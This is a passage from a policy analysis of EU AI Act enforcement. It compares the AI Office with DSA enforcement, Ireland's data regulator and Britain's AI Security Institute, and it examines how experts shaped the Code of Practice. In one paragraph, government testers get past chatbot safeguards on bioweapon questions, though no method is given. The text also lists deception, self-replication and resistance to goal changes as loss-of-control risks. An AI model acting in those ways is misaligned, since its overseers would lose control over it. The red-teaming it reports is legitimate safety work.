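The AI Act could fail in the same way, because it also relies heavily on companies to describe their own risks. A regulator can read a report carefully and still miss what the company left out. The DSA team was more than three times the size of the AI Office's safety unit, and Grok was available for anyone to try. The Commission began preparing its Grok case in the last quarter of 2025, before the worst headlines in January, but it had no formal case open when the images spread.

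### What American pressure changed

The X case also slowed down at a politically awkward time. The Commission took seven months to get from opening proceedings to its preliminary findings, then almost 17 more to reach a decision. During those 17 months, President Trump returned to office and the EU was negotiating with him over tariffs. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commission had delayed its decision because of the trade talks.

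A competition case against Google that year shows the role of political will even more clearly. In early September the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly stopped the Commission from announcing a fine over Google's advertising business. The Commission imposed the fine, €2.95 billion, a few days later. The investigators had already finished their work, so more staff would not have prevented the delay.

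Washington's reaction to the X fine extended to individuals. Later in December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the DSA, from entering the United States. Kremer wrote in a consultancy's newsletter of a chilling effect on EU officials, some of whom wondered whether they could still travel there as usual. One newsletter can't show how widespread that fear was, but officials who have to worry about visas have a reason to be cautious, and a larger budget won't remove it.

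Even so, the Commission planned to enforce its digital laws more strictly in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Heise's *DSA and DMA*. The dispute escalated in July, when American lawmakers asked Trump to open a trade investigation of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). By 23 July the Commission had fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The US trade representative said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*). A day later Trump announced an investigation of the EU's trade practices and accused it of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). He was also considering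 a new tariff (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*).

In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to annul its fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports the department's argument that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies that neither operate nor have a presence in the EU. An AI developer without a European office could easily make the same argument. A Commission spokesperson replied that "nothing will change because of a DSA case", but this is weak evidence of what the Commission will do, since a spokesperson would say so in any event.

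The Commission's later actions are better evidence that Trump's threats had not stopped it from pursuing a large American company. On 30 November it made a set of promises from Meta legally binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Three days later, in a new complaint, it preliminarily found that Meta had not protected users from scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

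It is harder to know whether American pressure affected the size of the fines. The amounts do not establish that the Commission finds it easier to be tough on Chinese companies. X's fine was much smaller than those for AliExpress and Temu, but the breaches were different, and Google's fine was larger than any of the three. Outsiders also cannot see the cases that officials decided not to open. On the available evidence, American pressure probably delayed some decisions by months but did not stop the Commission from making them.

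Such delays should worry frontier-risk experts more than consumer groups. A delay of several months in a case about misleading checkmarks does users fairly little harm, but the same delay in restricting a dangerous model could defeat the purpose of the decision.

### Ireland and the data protection rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Under it, the regulator in the country where a company has its European base leads most cross-border cases. Ireland has attracted so many technology companies that its regulator leads the cases against Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and many others.

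Its first fine on a large technology company was €450,000, imposed on Twitter in December 2020. In 2024 it issued 11 inquiry decisions with fines totalling €652 million, according to the press release reproduced in Dissent's *Ireland’s Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report* (2025). LinkedIn accounted for €310 million and Meta for €251 million, as the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024* reported. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts that year's fines at €530.8 million, almost all from one case against TikTok. That was nearly half of the €1.15 billion that national regulators across Europe imposed in 2025, a total given in MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*.

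The usual explanation for the slow start is a lack of resources, and the timing fits. The Irish regulator had about 110 staff at the end of 2018 and a budget of roughly €12 million, according to its annual reports. Its headcount is now more than two and a half times as large and its budget has more than doubled, while its fines have grown far more.

Research supports this explanation but does not prove it. For a 2024 report, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff at all 27 national data protection authorities and heard widespread complaints about shortages of staff and money. The interviewees were well placed to know, but they also had an interest in larger budgets. The Irish regulator made a similar case in response to doubts about its will to enforce the law. It asked for about €10 million more a year, saying it needed to counter an "unfair narrative" that it was soft on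 big technology companies, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025).

Some of the Irish regulator's largest fines suggest that the charge was partly fair. Other national authorities can object to a draft Irish decision, and if the regulators cannot agree, a board of all of them settles the dispute. In 2021 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but the fine rose to €225 million after the board intervened. Ireland proposed no fine in a case about Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but in 2023 the board told it to impose one. That fine was €1.2 billion, about 30% of the total fines the regulator has imposed since 2018.

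More investigators in Dublin would not have produced that fine, because Irish officials had already finished their work and reached a different conclusion. They may have been acting on an honest legal view, not out of timidity. Either way, the outcome changed because others had the power to overrule them.

Under the AI Act, neither the AI Board nor the scientific panel can make the Commission impose a fine or increase one. If the Commission is lenient with a developer, nobody else in the EU can insist on a stricter decision. Some people would like to move digital enforcement to an independent EU agency so that politicians who negotiate tariffs can't influence it. Independence alone would not be enough, because critics found the Irish regulator too lenient even though it is independent by law.

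New cases at the Irish regulator rose by 45% in 2025 to 16,160, and it closed only 11,734. Many complainants had used AI, which made their submissions longer and more complicated. A large share of the regulator's 295 staff deal with individual complaints, so that figure is not directly comparable with the Commission's 138. The AI Office will have the same workload problem if large numbers of people start using its complaint tool for AI systems.

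### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the institute in 2023 to test the most advanced models. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, or very roughly €76 million. That is considerably more than the Commission spent on supervising all large platforms combined under the DSA.

*Our 2025 year in review*, by the British institute's director, Beaumont (2025), describes a team of experts "drawn from around the world", whereas the AI Office can hire only EU citizens. Several of the institute's experts came from OpenAI and Google. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, describes the institute as a model for other countries. In May 2026 the reporters watched four specialists try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, the specialists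 turned to a custom algorithm.

The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* records that, through work like this, the institute found in December 2025 that AI systems were outperforming researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before. Its testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, though this was getting harder. Getting around the safeguards against one kind of biological misuse took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

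In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The test covers five languages and both text and speech. The institute also released part of its evaluation software, which other testers, including the AI Office, can use.

The institute's findings have led companies to change their products, which shows that experts can sometimes have influence without a statute. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had fixed weaknesses in their safeguards that the British institute and its American counterpart had found in testing. These are the companies' own accounts, and companies have good reason to publicise problems they have solved. But the changes were specific and technical, and would probably not have happened as soon without outside testers.

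The institute has much less influence over whether and when a company submits to testing. It cannot demand a model, an internal safety report or a list of incidents, and it cannot delay a release. Google told Time magazine in 2025 that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model publicly, so some people were already using it before the government's testers could look for serious flaws. The Commission could order access in such a case and fine a company that refused.

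Companies may also cooperate with the institute because it cannot punish them. A developer gets free testing from some of the best specialists, and an embarrassing result will not become evidence in a case against the developer. Giving the institute legal powers would secure access from reluctant companies but might make willing ones less open.

### Separating staff from political will

Enforcement increased after staffing did, both under the DSA and in Ireland. This supports the case for expanding the AI Office, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because regulators also get better with practice and older cases near completion while new staff are arriving. After the first few years of any new law, fines would probably rise even if the number of staff stayed the same.

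The evidence about political will is more specific, because a few cases show where the work stopped. The Google advertising fine stalled after the investigation was complete, and the Meta data transfer fine depended on an instruction from outside Ireland. In both cases, investigators had done enough for a decision. Staff shortages slow evidence gathering, while political pressure seems to matter most when someone has to approve a penalty.

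Outsiders can use this to judge the AI Office. If it spends a year requesting information without sending any preliminary findings, a lack of skilled staff is a likely explanation, although a cautious commissioner can also discourage officials from finishing. If it sends strong preliminary findings and then nothing happens for 17 months, hiring more engineers is unlikely to end the delay.

These comparisons have serious limits. Online platforms are more open to public view than a frontier model's training and internal testing, so the AI Office may need more expertise per case than the DSA team. American pressure grew while the DSA team was expanding, so their effects are difficult to separate. The Irish regulator deals with every kind of organisation, from hospitals to social networks, and the British institute was not designed to impose penalties. The three were not chosen at random, and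 comparisons with aviation or medicines regulators might lead to different conclusions. None of the three has had both a large staff able to test frontier models and the legal power to demand access to them, so there is no record of how AI companies behave when a regulator has both.

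## Where frontier-risk experts have shaped the rules and their enforcement

Frontier-risk experts wrote much of the safety code that the AI Office now applies, and some of them advise the office or work in it. They have plenty of access through seats, meetings and jobs, but their influence is harder to show, because that requires evidence that they changed a decision. The best evidence comes from the drafting of the Code of Practice. The experts have had much less success in getting the Commission to pay for enforcement.

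### A test for influence

Showing that experts influenced a decision requires knowing what they asked for, what the Commission decided, and what it would have decided without them. The first two are often documented, but the third is always partly a guess. That guess is more reliable if a powerful group opposed the advice and lost, if the decision contains details that only specialists would have thought of, or if officials had earlier planned something else.

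Officials can also follow advice that had little influence on their decision. Suppose they are already 90% likely to write to a company about its containment breaches, and an expert's suggestion raises this to 95%. Even if they send the letter, the advice added only five percentage points. An expert who raises the chance of a new testing rule from 10% to 40% adds 30 points, six times as much, even though the rule will probably still fail.

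### Who wrote the safety chapter

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft the Code. Nine of them worked on safety and security, including Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung of the research organisation GovAI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. They received 427 submissions before they started, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. No text could have satisfied every submission, so the drafters had real power, although the Commission and the member states had to approve the result.

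The final text reflects their field's concerns. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Article 55 of the Act mentions none of these, although a recital refers to problems of control and to models that copy themselves.

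Other drafters might still have produced a similar list. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers had promised to publish safety frameworks identifying the risks they would consider intolerable. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what companies were already doing or promising. Existing practice is the right baseline, because the Code changes little where a company already had a good policy and kept to it. It mainly adds a requirement that signatories give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports almost entirely unredacted. A company can quietly rewrite a voluntary policy, but a signatory must send the Office each new version with a list of the changes and the reasons for them.

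The rules on outside testing are better evidence of influence. Someone who works on AI governance at a non-profit told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, for its report *Coded for Privileged Access*, that the industry had pushed back against external evaluation. The final chapter still requires qualified outsiders to test a new model unless it is no riskier than one that already counts as safe, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable.

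The chapter says evaluators should get enough computing power and engineering help, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, with at least 20 working days suggested for most cases. These details look like the work of people who have run such tests, since officials drafting alone would probably have asked only for "adequate" testing.

### What the drafters lost between March and July

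The third draft appeared in March 2025 and the final Code in July. In between, the safety chapter became shorter and in places weaker.

| Subject | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Number of safety commitments | 16 | 10 |
| Protecting model weights | At least "SL3", a security level defined by the think tank RAND | The company sets its own goal, which must cover non-state attackers and insiders |
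| Outside scrutiny before release | Independent risk assessments, including model tests | Independent model tests |
| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment not to retaliate | Non-retaliation is one example of a healthy risk culture |
| Reviewing the company's safety framework | A separate commitment | Part of a review at least every 12 months |

Some of these losses are smaller than they look. The yearly review of a company's framework must still cover the framework's adequacy, and the text on retaliation survives, though only as an example. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, write that the final version removed both adequacy assessments and whistleblower protection. A company that sacked an engineer for writing to the AI Office would no longer clearly break a specific commitment, but it would struggle to argue that it had a healthy risk culture.

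The final chapter dropped the name of RAND's security level SL3 but kept most of its substance. It defines non-state attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company, which closely follows RAND's description of the attackers SL3 should stop. The chapter also dropped the explicit aim of reaching SL4 and SL5, which are meant for attacks by the most capable states. This is a serious loss for anyone worried about a foreign intelligence service stealing a frontier model.

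Other cuts made the Code harder to enforce, because a breach of a general principle is much harder to prove than a missed target. The third draft had already dropped key performance indicators, measurable targets that officials could have used to check compliance. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the final version also cut detail on companies' risk frameworks and relied more on general principles.

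Rights advocates lost more than frontier-risk experts did. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft of the code made that change. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters reasoned that a model's developer cannot know all its later uses, so the firms that build products on it should be responsible for protecting fundamental rights.

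The final Code still ranks systemic risks in practice, although Torchio and Goodger welcome it for no longer doing so. Every signatory must assess the four named risks. It must also consider discrimination when it looks for other risks, but it decides for itself whether discrimination is a systemic risk of its model. Frontier-risk experts may have kept their four risks mandatory partly because the largest developers were already testing for most of them and had less reason to object.

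### How much the companies changed

Companies had privileged access to the drafting of the Code. Developers attended workshops with the chairs that were closed to nearly everyone else, and 15 of the invited companies were American. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, organisers said only minor changes were still possible. Kroet reported that the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

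The companies' strongest leverage was that they could refuse to sign the Code. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest text. They argued that some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, which allowed those companies to demand a weaker text. Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year and knew the institution well, but he and Oueslati were openly arguing for a strong Code.

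Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained in March that drafts of the Code were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what they had agreed (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code.

Claims that companies influenced the Code should face an equally strict test. Companies asked for a shorter and more flexible Code and got one, but the chairs had their own reasons to simplify a long document that small teams at the AI Office would have to apply. The clearest case of company influence is the discrimination change, because the lobbying was specific and the new text matched it. The companies seem to have got only part of what they wanted on external testing.

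### What the chairs asked for next

On the day the Commission published the Code, the chairs of the safety chapter issued a statement saying what else the Commission needed to do. Their requests were specific, so whether the Commission met them is a good test of how much influence the experts kept after they finished drafting.

| Request in July 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 implementing the Act | About 40 in the safety unit, and 70 to 75 enforcing the Act |
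| Head-hunting, much higher pay and faster recruitment for technical staff | Ordinary contract posts on the Commission's pay scales |
| A clearer scope, for instance through a new computation threshold | Threshold unchanged and under review |
| A dedicated whistleblower channel with anonymous communication | Open since November 2025 |
| Regular reviews of the Code, for instance every two years | First review due by 2027 |
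| A unit to follow developments at the frontier | No separate unit, but the office reports on them |

The whistleblower channel is the nearest thing to a success. It opened four months after the statement and allows the anonymous exchanges that the chairs wanted. But the channel cost little, and officials may already have been considering one, since the third draft had mentioned an AI Office mailbox for such reports "if such a mailbox exists".

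The Commission did not meet the expensive requests. The safety unit has less than half the staff that the chairs wanted, and its recruiters still can't travel to California to persuade people to join, as Britain's AI Security Institute did. The chairs also praised the staff but said that urgent deadlines left nobody free to study where the technology was going. The AI Office now does at least part of that work. According to Uuk, in November it gave the Advisory Forum a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

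The delay in raising the threshold is a different kind of failure. The chairs had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that the existing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. Raising it would have saved the Commission work and pleased some national governments as well as the experts, so slow administration explains the delay better than hostility to the people who proposed the change.

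### Seats, reports and jobs

Four of the Code's 13 drafters now sit on the scientific panel: Anderljung, Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Céline Castets-Renard. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as their chair. He has worked on extreme risks from technology for more than a decade. The European Commission asked for expertise that many frontier-risk researchers have, so any fair selection would have included a good number of them.

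The overlap helps because people who wrote a measure know what it was for, but they may be slow to tell the AI Office that it doesn't work.

The panel's only known effect on a particular case so far is that it contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is more than access, but the European Commission has not identified the questions, so the extent of the panel's influence is unclear.

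Reports that interpret the Code could matter more in the long run. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which explains how companies should read Commitment 8. That commitment requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who monitors it and who checks that the arrangements work. The report analyses the wording, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. The official catalogue lists only the Commission's digital department as author, so it is unclear how much of the work outside experts did.

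A checklist like this can restore some of the detail that the drafters removed. For example, the Code already discourages companies from making the same executive responsible for releasing models and for monitoring their risks. With a checklist, an official knows which organisation chart to ask for. Companies don't have to follow such a report, but if they ignore it they will need to explain why their arrangement is just as good. The chairs had asked for continuing guidance of this kind, and it requires no new negotiation or company signatures.

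Specialists hired by the AI Office, such as Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, have the most direct way to influence its decisions. Someone who has run model evaluations will draft a different information request from someone who has only read about them. But these specialists work under instructions and can't approve fines. Outsiders also can't see the drafts that a superior rejected, so influence through recruitment is the hardest kind to demonstrate, even though it is the most plausible.

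### Advice that disappears from view

The Code leaves the most important judgement, which risks are acceptable, to the companies. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers and explains its reasoning to the AI Office. One company might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can help a biology student grow a known virus. Another might wait until a model can guide somebody with no training through the whole process. Both could produce a well-argued framework, and the AI Office would need its own biologists to show that the second company had set its limit too high.

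The third draft already let companies compare their models against criteria they had set themselves, so this was not a late concession to industry. The drafters probably allowed it because there was no agreed scientific standard. But it makes enforcement depend on how well officials can challenge a company's reasoning.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) argues more broadly that companies should have to disclose the choices they make in testing, such as when to stop and which results count as conclusive. It proposes a public taxonomy of such choices that would not dictate what companies choose. It also notes that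 Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would give officials a much closer view.

Companies also have a standing channel to the AI Office through the signatories' taskforce, which held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, less than seven weeks after the Commission announced the panel. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the taskforce discussed systemic risk management, among other subjects. It makes sense for a regulator to talk to the companies it regulates, but if the AI Office softened its reading of a measure after such a meeting, the experts who wrote the measure might never find out.

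Confidentiality makes the experts' influence hard to check. Panel members have signed declarations of confidentiality, and the public sees at most summaries of the companies' reports. This secrecy can hide both good advice that officials followed and advice they ignored. The Commission could partly solve the problem if, after each case closes, it published what the panel recommended and whether officials did it.

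### The United States

American frontier-risk experts gained influence at about the same time as the European ones and lost some of it sooner. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report on training runs above 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold the EU later adopted. Two days after the order, the government announced an AI Safety Institute inside its standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

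The reporting duty ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The institute stayed open, but its first director left in February. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

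Experts kept some role in the federal government after the change of president. The institute continued to test models because the new administration still wanted to know about national security risks. Researchers who study biological weapons probably lost less influence than those who study loss of control. The voluntary testing outlasted the compulsory duty, so binding rules do not always last longer. One person could cancel the order that created the duty, while people in government who used the testing wanted it to continue.

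In autumn 2026 Washington moved partly back towards oversight, most directly through the Federal Trade Commission's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The new Congress first sits in January 2027, so the election has not yet changed any law.

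US states have given American experts a second way to influence the law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict frontier-model bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Rishi Bommasani, who was also a vice-chair for the EU's Code, helped lead the writing of their report. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which adopted several of the report's recommendations, including published safety frameworks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Expert influence is better documented here than in most cases in Brussels, because the veto shows what Newsom would not accept before he received the advice. But the second bill was also milder, so the advice can't fully explain why he signed it.

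New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalties in both states are small by European standards, with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Congress can also override the state laws, and Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

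The European and American rules support each other to some extent. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for a frontier developer, draws mainly on the EU's Code and secondarily on other sources, including California's SB 53. A company can therefore write one framework for both. If enforcement in Brussels weakened, the company would still need much of that framework for California.

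### The incidents as a rival explanation

The summer's break-ins may explain the experts' recent prominence better than the AI Act does. The panel's special meeting in October and the questions that followed were about those incidents. The Federal Trade Commission wrote to the same two companies within days of that meeting, although the US has no federal law on frontier AI. A government whose hospitals and banks might be attacked next has good reason to consult specialists, even if no law requires it.

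| | Before the incidents became public | After the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Publishes the Code, opens the whistleblower channel, appoints the panel | Consults the panel and questions OpenAI and Anthropic |
| US federal government | Revokes the reporting duty and renames the institute | Questions OpenAI and Anthropic |

The incidents cannot explain what happened before July 2026. The Commission took applications for the panel in the summer of 2025 and appointed it about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials kept setting up the Act's institutions because the law required them to, even while the US government was dropping its rules and the EU had turned towards deregulation. Concern about Anthropic's Mythos was growing in spring 2026, but most of this work had started earlier.

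The comparison still isn't a controlled experiment, because the United States changed president in 2025 and is home to most of the companies concerned. Europe might also have kept some kind of expert panel without a binding law, as Britain kept its institute.

After July, the incidents probably mattered more. They explain why a senior commissioner held a special meeting with the panel and why loss of control became the first subject on which the AI Office pressed individual companies in detail. This fits Haas's account that governments turn to experts when events leave them unsure what to do. The law had already determined which experts Virkkunen would meet and given the AI Office a way to put their questions to the companies.

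The law may also be why OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, although Herbosch and Hennis disagree about whether the company had to.

So far, though, the AI Office has done little about the incidents beyond what the Federal Trade Commission has done under older, more general laws. Both have asked the companies for information. The AI Act's advantage would be much clearer if the European Commission used its power to order access to a model and had the panel's specialists help test it.
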